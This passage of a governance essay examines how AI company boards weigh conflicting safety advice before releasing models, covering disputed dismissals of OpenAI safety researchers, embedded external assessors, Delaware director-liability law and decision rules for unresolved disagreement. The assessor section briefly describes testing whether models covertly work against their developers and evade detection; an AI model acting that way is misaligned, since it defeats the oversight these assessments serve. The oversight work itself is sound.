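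OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR the three had broken the rules more than once, and not only in their dealings with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. But it has not said publicly what any of them did, and Korbak says he received nothing in writing.

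The committee has not replied in public, as far as is known. It may have investigated in private.

An outsider can't tell who is right. The researchers have an obvious interest in calling their dismissal retaliation, and OpenAI has an equally obvious interest in denying it. An employer may also have good reasons not to publish details about former staff. The committee can still find out, because nearly everything in the last column is a written record that a director could read without knowing anything about AI.

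The committee should care about the dismissals even if they were fair, because they may discourage staff from warning it. Suppose again that 2 percent of models are seriously dangerous, and that safety staff warn the committee about 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 10 percent of the safe ones. If the committee hears no warning, the chance of danger falls from 2 percent to 0.2 percent. If fear halves both warning rates, to 45 and 5 percent, the chance falls only to 1.2 percent. That is above 1 percent, the stricter of the earlier cut-offs, so hearing no warning is no longer enough to approve a release. A warning still raises the chance of danger as much as before, but the committee receives only half as many warnings.

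The dispute also involves the directors' own sources. Korbak and colleagues write that Balesni had discussed his work on monitoring with board members and senior executives. They also mention rumours about a "board-level memo", which they say nobody at OpenAI raised with them. If staff are unsure whether they may talk to directors, the committee can tell them.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, describes a similar sequence of events. According to Mowshowitz's summary of his account in *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner wrote a memo about poor cybersecurity, shared it with the board after a serious incident, was reprimanded for doing so, and later lost his job for an alleged leak. This is only his side. But in both cases the stated offence was mishandling information, and it is hard to warn outsiders or directors about a danger without passing on information. A board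 could require its safety committee to review the evidence before the company dismisses any safety researcher who has recently contacted a director or an outside assessor. The committee wouldn't have to protect people who had leaked secrets.

### The preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that, at the end of July, OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, it is undisputed that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

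The two sides may therefore disagree mostly about what counts as a team. A more useful question for directors is whether anyone still combines the separate results. A model could stay just inside the limit in each area and still be worrying overall, for instance if it is fairly good at both breaking into computers and improving its own code. The committee could compare the last combined assessment before July with the first one after it, and check who wrote and signed each.

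If the committee gets its only overall picture from the head of safety, it depends heavily on one person's judgment. Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. Whatever the merits of that decision, a committee can't rely on one executive alone to report on a dispute that executive was part of.

### A source that management does not write

Embedded assessors are outside researchers who work in a company's offices and use some of its internal systems. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic promised to bring some in, and Altman promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

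Six METR employees now work at Anthropic as independent evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that Anthropic can require the evaluators to remove some sensitive information. It cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). METR is funded by donations, though AI companies have given it free use of their models.

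METR's work on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report illustrates what directors could gain. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

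In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR, unlike Anthropic, thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. A director needs no training in machine learning to see that 1.97 is very close to 2, or to ask why the public version sounded more certain than the private one. A director who saw only the public version, however, would have needed an outside reviewer to know that there were questions to ask.

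An assessor can also get a company to change its report. After reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version in line with METR's updated review, and promised to publish another review if other changes affected its opinion.

In November, OpenAI announced its own programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations, whose tasks and terms differ greatly.

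| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Who gets the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour, over six weeks | The public, with redactions; the Safety and Security Committee, in full |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice, over four months | The public, in two reports with possible redactions |
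| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest training run of one type, and later its monitoring systems | The public, with possible redactions |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly OpenAI's researchers; some publication |

Transluce has the clearest route to the directors. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce may not publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, but that OpenAI's safety committee receives the complete findings. If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can take the matter directly to the committee. A board should want the same terms from every assessor, because otherwise its directors may learn only what is made public.

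### What the assessors cannot see or say

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Sydney Von Arx, an AI safety researcher, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal chat. If employees who are not on an approved list contact Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

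The rule about conversations matters most for a board. A worried engineer who would not write to a director might talk to an assessor at the next desk, but probably not if the company has to hear about it first. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that also bar Apollo from publishing what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This reasonably protects OpenAI from published gossip, but there is less reason to keep the same information from the committee, which could hear it in confidence and check it.

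By early December, the limits themselves were in dispute. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Von Arx's group, Nightingale, said this might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

One term partly makes up for the restrictions by allowing Apollo, METR and Transluce to say publicly when a restriction has affected their conclusions. Transluce will also list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Directors can learn from a list of refusals that the evidence exists, which they need to know before they can draw conclusions from silence about it. They can also ask for the missing item themselves, and management would find it much harder to refuse its own board. Redactions have not always mattered much in practice. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March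 2026)*, which covered four companies, that it had noted every case where missing information was important to its conclusions.

The assessors have incentives too. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, which removes the most obvious incentive. But it hopes to do a larger assessment with deeper access in early 2027, and OpenAI will decide how much access it gets. Goodfire reportedly turned down an offer, or at least an approach, from OpenAI to buy it for more than $5 billion. That suggests independence, but Mowshowitz still thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work. The committee, not management, should therefore choose the assessors and decide whether to invite them back.

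### Whether the findings arrive in time

METR published its review of Anthropic's July models on 5 November, almost four months after the date it assessed. Transluce's six weeks began in early December, and Apollo's four months will run into 2027. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Delaying publication is sensible when a finding would help attackers, but the committee needs to hear about the finding before it approves a release, without waiting for the fix.

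Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded assessment may achieve little if its findings have little influence on decisions. So far, no embedded assessor's finding is publicly known to have stopped or delayed a release. A committee could give the findings more influence by refusing to approve any model until the assessor has told it, even in a single page, what is still unresolved.

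The board would also have to check that someone is assessing the right danger. OpenAI's first assessments focus on whether models behave as intended during training and internal use. In the invented dispute over the virus, the safety lead wants outsiders to attack the safeguards that stop customers from misusing a model, and none of the four assignments clearly covers that. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. A board that already has outside assessors may still have to hire another team to examine the question its experts disagree about.

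## Legal protection for directors who rely on conflicting advice

If a board hires another team, releases the model on its advice, and someone then uses the model in an attack, shareholders could sue the directors for the company's losses. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law would govern most of these claims. That law strongly protects directors who trusted the wrong expert, but protects them much less if they ignored a warning.

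### The business judgment rule

Directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders, as the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains. When stockholders challenge a business decision, Delaware courts presume under the business judgment rule that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed the decision was best for the company.

Shareholders can overcome the business judgment rule by showing disloyalty, bad faith or gross negligence, which is much worse than ordinary carelessness. Otherwise, the court will leave the decision alone unless it had no rational business purpose. The duty of care is almost entirely about how directors reached a decision, rather than whether the decision was good.

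*Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law* (Uebler, 2010) quotes a judge's explanation of the rule. Directors usually own little of the company, so they gain little when a risk succeeds but could owe the whole loss when it fails. Suppose a director owns 0.01 percent of a company, and a project is equally likely to gain $300 million or lose $100 million. Her shares would earn her $10,000 on average. But even a 1 percent chance that a court would make her repay any loss would cost her $500,000 on average, so she would vote against a project that shareholders should want.

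This argument is weaker for a possible catastrophe. Shareholders can spread their money over many companies and may want each to take risks, but the victims of an AI-assisted attack would not share in the gains. The rule still protects directors, but only against claims that they failed the company. Regulators, prosecutors and victims may be able to bring cases under other laws.

Delaware law also expects more of directors than courts enforce. Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* distinguishes the standard of conduct, which describes what directors should do, from the standard of review, the test a court applies. A board could pass the court's test with a much worse process than the briefing described earlier.

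### What the reliance defence requires

Under the reliance defence in section 141(e) of the Delaware Code (*§ 141. Board of directors*), directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on company records or on reports from officers, employees and board committees. They may also rely on an outsider who was chosen with reasonable care on the company's behalf, if they reasonably believe the subject is within that person's expertise. Delaware amended other parts of its corporation law in 2025 but did not change this subsection.

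The leading case concerns Michael Ovitz, who left Disney with a payment allegedly worth more than $140 million after barely a year as president. The directors had relied on a pay expert, Graef Crystal, who later regretted that nobody had calculated the cost of dismissing Ovitz early. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the Delaware Supreme Court held that Crystal's hindsight did not defeat the directors' defence. It gave six examples of what could defeat it. The right-hand column applies these to the invented dispute over the virus.

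| What shareholders could show | How it might happen |
|---|---|
| The directors did not in fact rely on the expert | They chose the launch date before reading the review |
| They did not rely in good faith | They knew that management had told the reviewer what to conclude |
| They could not reasonably believe that the subject was within the expert's competence | They asked a machine-learning engineer whether an answer would help someone grow a virus |
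| They were at fault for a careless choice of expert | They let the chief executive pick a friend and asked no questions |
| They overlooked something so obvious that this was grossly negligent, whatever the expert said | Nobody asked to see the three disputed answers |
| The decision amounted to waste or fraud | They told customers about an outside test that never took place |

The Disney shareholders rewrote their complaint to allege that the directors had exercised no judgment at all, a more serious accusation than exercising it badly. In 2003 the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's main business court, let the case proceed. The directors eventually won after a trial.

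The directors of Trans Union had lost an earlier case. In 1980 the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, asked them to approve a sale of the company at $55 a share. He spoke for 20 minutes, and they agreed after about two hours without reading the merger agreement or seeing a valuation. The head of finance said that $55 was at the low end of a fair range, but he had not done a study to value the company. Shortly before the meeting, he had told other managers that the price was too low.

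In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors grossly negligent. It rejected their reliance defence because Van Gorkom, the chief executive, knew too little about the agreement he described, and because the finance chief's remark was no substitute for a valuation. The court required "good faith, not blind, reliance". Directors may likewise be unable to rely safely on a chief executive's statement that "the tests look fine".

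The next year, Delaware's legislature allowed companies to adopt a charter provision that bars shareholders from collecting damages from directors for carelessness, even gross carelessness. Most large companies have one. It does not cover disloyalty or bad faith, so directors now have most reason to fear those accusations.

### When two qualified advisers disagree

The safety lead and the chief executive both work for the company, so a report from either could support the defence. Section 141(e) has no rule for contradictory reports, so it does not require directors to follow the better-qualified adviser, take the more cautious advice or hire a third expert. *Brehm* does not settle the question either, because Disney's directors had only one pay expert.

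Directors who consider both reports and have an honest reason for preferring one are probably protected even if they choose wrongly. Choosing between competent advisers is a business judgment, which a court would be reluctant to second-guess. But a director who knows about the safety lead's warning can't treat the chief executive's report as the only one. Directors must consider important information that is reasonably available, and that clearly includes a written warning from the company's own safety lead.

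California's nonprofit law is more explicit. It protects directors who rely on others only if they make reasonable inquiries when circumstances call for them and rely "without knowledge that would cause such reliance to be unwarranted". Under that wording, the safety lead's objection would not prevent the directors from relying on the chief executive, but they would probably have to look into the objection first.

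In a lawsuit over conflicting advice, the evidence would probably concern these questions:

- **Choice of expert.** Who proposed the reviewer, and is the reviewer qualified on the point in dispute?
- **Knowledge of the other view.** Did the directors read the safety lead's objection, or only the chief executive's summary of it?
- **Shopping for an opinion.** Did management approach several reviewers until one agreed, or narrow the question until the answer had to be yes?
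- **The written record.** Do papers from before the decision show why the directors preferred one adviser?

The law is less clear on whether a director with a personal stake in the decision can use this defence. Uebler criticises the Court of Chancery for limiting it to disinterested directors. He argues that anyone who relied honestly and reasonably on an expert should not be liable for the expert's mistake. The 2025 amendments gave some protection to transactions in which a director has an interest, if disinterested directors who know the facts approve them in good faith and without gross negligence. Releasing a model is not normally a transaction between the company and a director, so a chief executive whose bonus depends on the launch should not count on this protection. The chief executive could reduce the problem by presenting their case and then leaving the vote to the other directors.

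### A second opinion that could not rescue the first

A dispute over gas pipelines provides a recent example of opinion shopping. Loews, an American conglomerate, controlled Boardwalk, a pipeline partnership with outside investors. Boardwalk's general partner, which Loews owned, could buy out the investors if a lawyer gave a written opinion. The lawyer had to conclude that the partnership's tax status would probably cause a significant fall in the highest rates its pipelines could charge. In March 2018 the federal energy regulator announced changes to its tax policy, and Loews asked the law firm Baker Botts for the opinion.

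In *Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP*, Justice Traynor (2025) describes the doubts of the people who knew most about rates. A Baker Botts partner who specialised in the regulator's work said the changes were not final and probably would not affect Boardwalk's rates. An outside expert called the rates in the supporting analysis meaningless. A former commissioner of the regulator, now at the law firm Skadden, wrote that he would prefer to wait.

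The lead lawyer at Baker Botts, who had drafted the buyout clause in 2005, made a simpler argument: rates depend on costs, and costs include a tax allowance, so removing the allowance must lower the rates. His argument did not address whether anyone would bring the formal case needed to change a rate, which the specialists thought unlikely. Skadden then advised that it would be reasonable to accept the Baker Botts opinion, but did not endorse its conclusion. Loews's company bought the investors' units for about $1.5 billion. Within a day, the regulator issued final decisions that left Boardwalk's rates unaffected.

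In 2021 the trial judge found that Baker Botts had contrived its opinion to suit the client, and awarded the investors about $690 million. Chief Justice Seitz (2022) reversed the award in *Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP v. Bandera Master Fund LP*. Under the partnership's contract, anyone who reasonably relied on a competent lawyer's advice was conclusively presumed to have acted in good faith, and the decision-makers had relied on Skadden.

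In December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court voted three to two to uphold the finding of bad faith against Baker Botts, and held that Skadden's advice could not make up for it. The two dissenting justices thought it was enough for the lawyers to believe sincerely in their own reading of the clause, according to a summary by the law firm Morris James (*Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP*, 2026). The general partner had broken the contract but still owed no damages. The investors could continue a claim against Loews, and in January 2026 the court also revived part of another claim (*Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP*, 2026).

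The case is an imperfect guide for corporate directors, because the contract had removed the general partner's usual duties and given it an unusually strong reliance defence. Section 141(e) protects directors only if they rely on advice in good faith, so those who knew an opinion was contrived would probably lose that protection.

A board could repeat the pattern without noticing. In the dispute over the virus, management might ask one reviewer whether the safeguards stop the ten familiar tricks and a second whether the first review was reasonable. Both could honestly say yes, but the directors would still have no answer to the safety lead's question about what skilled outsiders might try.

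### Why ignoring a warning is riskier than rejecting it

Directors also have to watch for problems that nobody has brought to them for a decision. In *Caremark* (1996), the Court of Chancery held that they must try in good faith to set up a system for reporting serious problems to the board. Under later rulings, directors are liable if they make no such effort, or if they have a system but consciously ignore the warnings they receive through it. Either failure breaches the duty of loyalty, so the charter provision that excuses carelessness does not protect them.

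*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) arose after a listeria outbreak at the ice cream company Blue Bell killed three people. Shareholders alleged that managers had received positive tests for listeria, but that the board had no food safety committee and no regular time for discussing safety. Blue Bell made only ice cream, so the Delaware Supreme Court called food safety "mission critical" and let the case proceed.

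Boeing's directors faced similar claims after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that, after the first crash, the directors accepted the chief executive's assurances that the aircraft was safe instead of investigating. In 2021 the Court of Chancery let the shareholders sue over both the lack of a system for monitoring safety and the response to the first crash. Boeing's insurers settled for $237.5 million, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The directors had a report from an officer, but a fatal crash was a very strong reason to seek other advice too.

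These claims are still hard to win. In a 2023 ruling about sexual harassment at McDonald's, the Delaware courts required shareholders to show that directors knew of a problem and consciously ignored it. Even a grossly negligent response did not meet that standard, and the McDonald's directors escaped liability because they had responded. In 2009 the Court of Chancery refused to hold Citigroup's directors liable for failing to notice how much business risk the bank was taking. Posner, a lawyer who summarised the ruling, quotes the court's warning against "hindsight evaluations" of business decisions.

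Directors of an AI company would probably argue that the danger of a model is a business risk, as in the Citigroup case. Shareholders would reply that it is a safety risk central to the company's work, as in the Blue Bell case. The shareholders' argument is stronger when the law requires the company to manage the danger. A 2025 California law requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and directors may not knowingly break the law for profit.

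| What the board does about the safety lead's warning | Likely accusation | Legal risk to directors |
|---|---|---|
| Has no system through which it could hear the warning | No attempt at oversight | High |
| Reads the warning and does nothing | Consciously ignoring a danger | High |
| Asks a few poor questions and approves the release | Gross negligence | Low, if the charter bars damages for it |
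| Hears both sides and explains why it prefers the chief executive's advice | A bad decision | Very low |
| Does the same, but knows that the release breaks a safety law | Deliberate lawbreaking | High, however good the explanation |

### Companies with a public purpose

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company materially affects. A director can therefore vote for a delay to protect possible victims without having to argue that the delay will help the share price.

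Only shareholders, not the victims, can sue to enforce this balance. At a listed company, they must own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. An informed and disinterested decision is lawful unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Immediate release and a three-month delay could easily both meet this standard. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with two attorneys general is stricter because it puts safety decisions ahead of financial considerations.

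Directors of a California nonprofit must use the care of an ordinarily prudent person, including reasonable inquiry. Nonprofits have no shareholders, so the state's attorney general does much of the enforcement. OpenAI's foundation is in California but is a Delaware nonprofit. The Delaware Code extends section 141, which contains the reliance defence, to Delaware nonprofits unless their charters provide otherwise. The foundation's directors can therefore use that defence, although California's attorney general also supervises its charitable assets.

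### The tsunami estimate at TEPCO

Directors sometimes respond to a warning by asking for more research instead of accepting or rejecting it. Executives of the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) did this three years before a tsunami destroyed its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant.

In 2002 a Japanese government panel concluded that a large tsunami-causing earthquake could occur anywhere along a trench off the country's Pacific coast, including the part near Fukushima, where nobody had recorded one. Some experts doubted this, and the method engineers normally used implied a wave of less than 6 metres at TEPCO's nuclear plant there. In 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary recalculated the height using the panel's assumption and got up to 15.7 metres. The plant's main buildings stood on ground 10 metres above the sea.

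Staff took the figure to Sakae Muto, a senior executive in the nuclear division. In July 2008 he decided to have the Japan Society of Civil Engineers study the panel's assumption before TEPCO built any defences. His superior, Ichiro Takekuro, accepted the decision. The plant kept running, and the company had built no protection against such a wave when the tsunami of March 2011 flooded the plant, causing three reactors to melt down.

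Shareholders sued on the company's behalf. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered Muto, Takekuro, the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata and the former president Masataka Shimizu to pay TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen, then about $95 billion. The sum covered 7.1 trillion yen of compensation to victims, 4.6 trillion for decontamination and 1.6 trillion for dismantling the reactors. The court found the panel's assessment reliable enough to require action. It accepted that Muto could reasonably ask for a study, but held that he should not have left the plant unprotected in the meantime. TEPCO could have made the important rooms watertight, and the court thought this would probably have prevented the disaster.

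In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court reversed the whole award. It held that the panel's assessment had not given the executives enough reason to foresee such a tsunami, or to stop the reactors while the company built defences. Three months earlier, Japan's Supreme Court had upheld the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro in a related criminal case. The shareholders said they would take their case to the Supreme Court.

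The two civil courts considered the same contested estimate and disagreed mainly about how much evidence should force a company to act. Delaware's courts would probably have protected Muto, because he responded to the warning by consulting a qualified body. But the District Court's distinction is useful to a board even if it has no legal force there. Further research leaves people exposed if the dangerous activity continues in the meantime. Three months of outside testing avoids that problem only if it happens before launch. A board that launches first could at least limit who can use the model until the results arrive.

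### Better judgment or better records

Critics can reasonably say that this law rewards paperwork. Suppose one board picks the right side in 84 percent of disputes and another in 58 percent, the same rates as the judges in the best and worst of the debate experiments. Delaware law protects both boards equally if they hear the two advisers and record a plausible reason for their choice. A lawyer can write minutes that list everyone's arguments even if the directors had already made up their minds.

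Shareholders may now find it harder to uncover bad faith. They can ask to inspect a company's records before suing, but since the 2025 amendments they normally get formal documents such as minutes and board papers, and seldom emails. In the Boardwalk case, much of the evidence came from emails, drafts and lawyers' notes that the investors obtained through the lawsuit.

The best defence of the law is that judges are usually non-experts too. Uebler quotes a Delaware judge who wrote that valuing a company is uncertain for a finance expert and more so for a lay person, "even one who wears judicial robes". A judge who had to decide whether 300 tests were enough would face the novice/two-expert problem, and would also already know the outcome. Care, honesty and conflicts of interest are easier to judge. *Where is the Care in Caremark?* (Kershaw, 2025) describes a tension in every organisation between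 using expertise and controlling it. Section 141(e) mostly encourages boards to use experts, and the oversight cases add a minimum of control.

Some records are also hard to produce without doing part of the work of judging the advice. If the board's papers include the safety lead's objection in her own words and a written answer to each point, somebody had to read the objection and think of an answer. The law therefore probably improves the worst boards, which would otherwise ask no questions, but gives adequate boards little reason to improve.

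A board that wants more than legal protection should also record each adviser's estimate of the probability of harm, the result that would have changed its decision, and a date for checking what happened. A court may never need these details, but without them the directors will struggle to learn whether they trusted the right adviser.

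## Rules for deciding when the disagreement stays unresolved

Two advisers may still give very different probabilities after a board has heard them both, hired an outside assessor and kept excellent records. The directors then need a rule for turning those probabilities into a decision. Several reasonable rules exist, and they can lead to opposite decisions from the same probabilities.

With new figures for the virus dispute, severe harm would mean a loss of 1,000 units, while a three-month delay would mean a loss of 10 and prevent the harm. The units can be dollars or anything else, because only the ratio matters. The safety lead puts the chance that an immediate release leads to severe harm at 5 percent, and the chief executive puts it at 0.1 percent. The expected loss from release is therefore 50 by her estimate and 1 by his. Immediate release is better than delay only if the probability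 is below 1 percent, so her estimate supports delay and his supports release.

### Two ways to average

A pooling rule is a formula that combines several experts' probabilities into one. Linear pooling takes the ordinary average, which here is 2.55 percent. At that probability, release has an expected cost of 25.5, so the board should delay.

Logarithmic pooling averages the logarithms of the odds, which is the same as multiplying the two odds and taking the square root. The safety lead's odds are 1 to 19 and the chief executive's are 1 to 999:

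√(1/19 × 1/999) ≈ 1/138

That is a probability of about 0.7 percent and an expected cost of about 7, so the board should release.

The two rules make different assumptions about the disagreement. The ordinary average is right if one adviser has the correct figure and the directors have no idea which. The expected cost is then equally likely to be 50 or 1. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for this method when a listener tends to trust the experts but can't tell which one to believe. Logarithmic pooling makes more sense if each adviser has read the evidence honestly and is wrong by some unknown factor. The chief executive's figure is ten times below the line and the safety lead's is only five times above it, so the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is below the line.

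*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that logarithmic pooling gives substantial weight to low probabilities and typically does better than linear pooling on real data. This is some reason to prefer it, but a weaker one for catastrophes, which are too rare to provide much data. Mathematics does not settle the choice either, because every scoring method that rewards honest forecasts has its own matching pooling rule, according to *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022). Choosing between the rules is therefore partly a choice about which mistakes to punish most.

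Each rule can also give different answers depending on how the board does the calculation. Suppose the board learns something that is 20 times as likely if release would cause harm than if it would not. If both advisers update their estimates and the board then averages them, it gets 27 percent. If it updates its old average instead, it gets 34 percent. Logarithmic pooling gives the same answer in either order, but its answer can change when a risk is divided into parts. Suppose the safety lead's 5 percent consists of 4 percent for a virus and 1 percent for a cyberattack, while the chief executive's 0.1 percent consists of 0.01 percent and 0.09 percent. Pooling the two dangers separately and adding the results gives 0.5 percent instead of 0.7. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* points out that no formula avoids both problems. *Aggregating incoherent agents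 who disagree* (2017) finds that each method succeeds where the other fails.

For a board, exaggeration is probably the more serious problem. If the chief executive lowers his estimate from 0.1 to 0.001 percent, the ordinary average hardly changes, but the logarithmic average falls from 0.7 to 0.07 percent. If he answers zero, the logarithmic average is zero whatever the safety lead's estimate. Under ordinary averaging, the safety lead can guarantee a delay by giving any figure above 2 percent, because the chief executive can't go below zero to offset it. The directors should therefore choose the rule before they see the estimates.

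Directors also don't have to weight the advisers equally, and Cooke's test questions are one way to set the weights. Ordinary averaging favors delay if the safety lead gets more than about 18 percent of the weight, and logarithmic pooling favors it if she gets more than about 58 percent. A director who gives her a weight between those two figures, as many would, gets different answers from the two rules and has to decide which to trust. A director who is almost sure that the chief executive is the better judge can give her less than 18 percent, and then both rules favor release.

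### Minimax regret

Directors who don't want to assign weights can use minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best one available. If the safety lead is right, releasing costs 50 and delaying costs 10, so the regret from releasing is 40. If the chief executive is right, delaying costs 10 and releasing costs 1, so the regret from delaying is 9. Directors following this rule would delay, because the largest regret from delaying is smaller.

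When two estimates fall on opposite sides of the 1 percent line, release has the larger regret exactly when their average is above 1 percent. Comparing regrets is therefore equivalent to using the ordinary average and adds no second argument for delay.

The methods can give different answers when there are more advisers. If nine people say 0.1 percent and one says 5 percent, the average is 0.59 percent, which favours release. Minimax regret uses only the highest and lowest estimates, so the regrets are still 40 for releasing and 9 for delaying, which favours delay. A stricter version compares outcomes without using probabilities. Releasing a model that causes harm has a regret of 990, and delaying a harmless one has a regret of 10. A board that followed this version would never release anything that could conceivably cause severe harm.

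### Letting one person say no

A company can also skip the averaging and let any one of several reviewers stop a release. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984) compares hierarchies, in which a project needs approval at every level, with polyarchies, in which any one decision-maker can approve it. The paper shows that polyarchies accept more projects if people judge equally well in both. Sah and Stiglitz thought polyarchies performed better under the more plausible conditions, but they were modelling economic projects in general, and few failed projects cost 100 times as much as postponed ones.

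Five reviewers with vetoes work like a hierarchy. If each wrongly objects to 10 percent of safe models, 41 percent of safe models get at least one objection (1 − 0.9⁵). If each misses 40 percent of dangerous models, all five miss about 1 percent (0.4⁵). The board could instead require two or three objections to block a release. The table uses the costs above and counts a model as dangerous if releasing it would cause the severe harm.

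| Objections needed to stop a release | Safe models delayed | Dangerous models released | Average cost per model if 2% are dangerous | If 5% are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 1% | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| Two | 8% | 9% | 2.7 | 5.6 |
| Three | 0.9% | 32% | 6.6 | 16.3 |

Individual vetoes are best only if more than about 4 percent of models are dangerous. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) studies this choice more generally, including how much consensus a committee should require and how that changes with the circumstances.

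The 1 percent figure holds only if the reviewers' errors are independent, which is unlikely if all five use the company's own tests. If a fifth of dangerous models have a flaw those tests can't reveal, and each reviewer misses a quarter of the rest, each still misses 40 percent overall, but about 20 percent get past all five. Two reviewers who use different methods protect a company more than several who use the same one.

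A common and reasonable objection to vetoes and other worst-case rules is that they give control to whoever is most alarmed. If 2 percent of models are dangerous and only one of the five reviewers objects, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 0.5 percent, because four fairly good reviewers not objecting is stronger evidence than one objecting. But this again assumes that the reviewers are equally skilled and judge independently. If the objector is the only virologist and the other four are machine-learning researchers, their silence is weak evidence about a virus. The same is true if they are afraid to speak.

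A board can keep the veto but limit it. It could put the objection through the briefing described earlier, where the objector has to say what would change her mind. It could also let the directors overrule her if they give written reasons. Ordinary majority voting has the opposite weakness, since a group with a shared blind spot can outvote the one person who sees the danger.

### The unilateralist's curse

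A veto causes too many delays for the same reason that letting each party act alone causes too many launches: one party's mistake is enough to decide the outcome. Suppose five companies could each release the same dangerous model, and each has a 40 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one will release it.

When several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each follows their own judgment, the action happens more often than it should. The person who acts is usually the one who most underestimated the harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar problem in auctions, where the winner may be the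 bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

Their remedy is a principle of conformity, under which people give some weight to what the others would decide. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that, as Bostrom and his co-authors concede, history does not clearly support this principle. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse does not apply to all agents. Someone who knows that others have considered the same choice and held back can treat that as evidence against acting, and so act less often.

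This advice applies to both sides of the boardroom dispute. A chief executive who is ready to release a model that two rivals have held back should ask what led them to do so, and a reviewer who alone wants to stop a release should ask why the other four reviewers did not object.

### Who has to prove what

A board can avoid choosing a formula in the middle of a dispute by deciding beforehand who has the burden of proof. In the invented case, as before the Challenger launch, neither side can prove its claim, so the side with the burden loses. Since a mistaken release can cost 100 times as much as a mistaken delay, it makes sense to put the burden on whoever wants to release. The board also has to say what evidence would satisfy it, because nobody can prove that a model is completely safe.

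Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) recommends that AI developers make "a strong argument" that their models will not lead to catastrophe. This rightly puts the burden of proof on developers, but the policy acknowledges that companies may have very different views of what makes a good risk assessment. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make that judgment. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the risk, however, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Other boards could adopt this requirement, because an executive who wants to launch a model can almost always make that argument.

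### Releasing in stages

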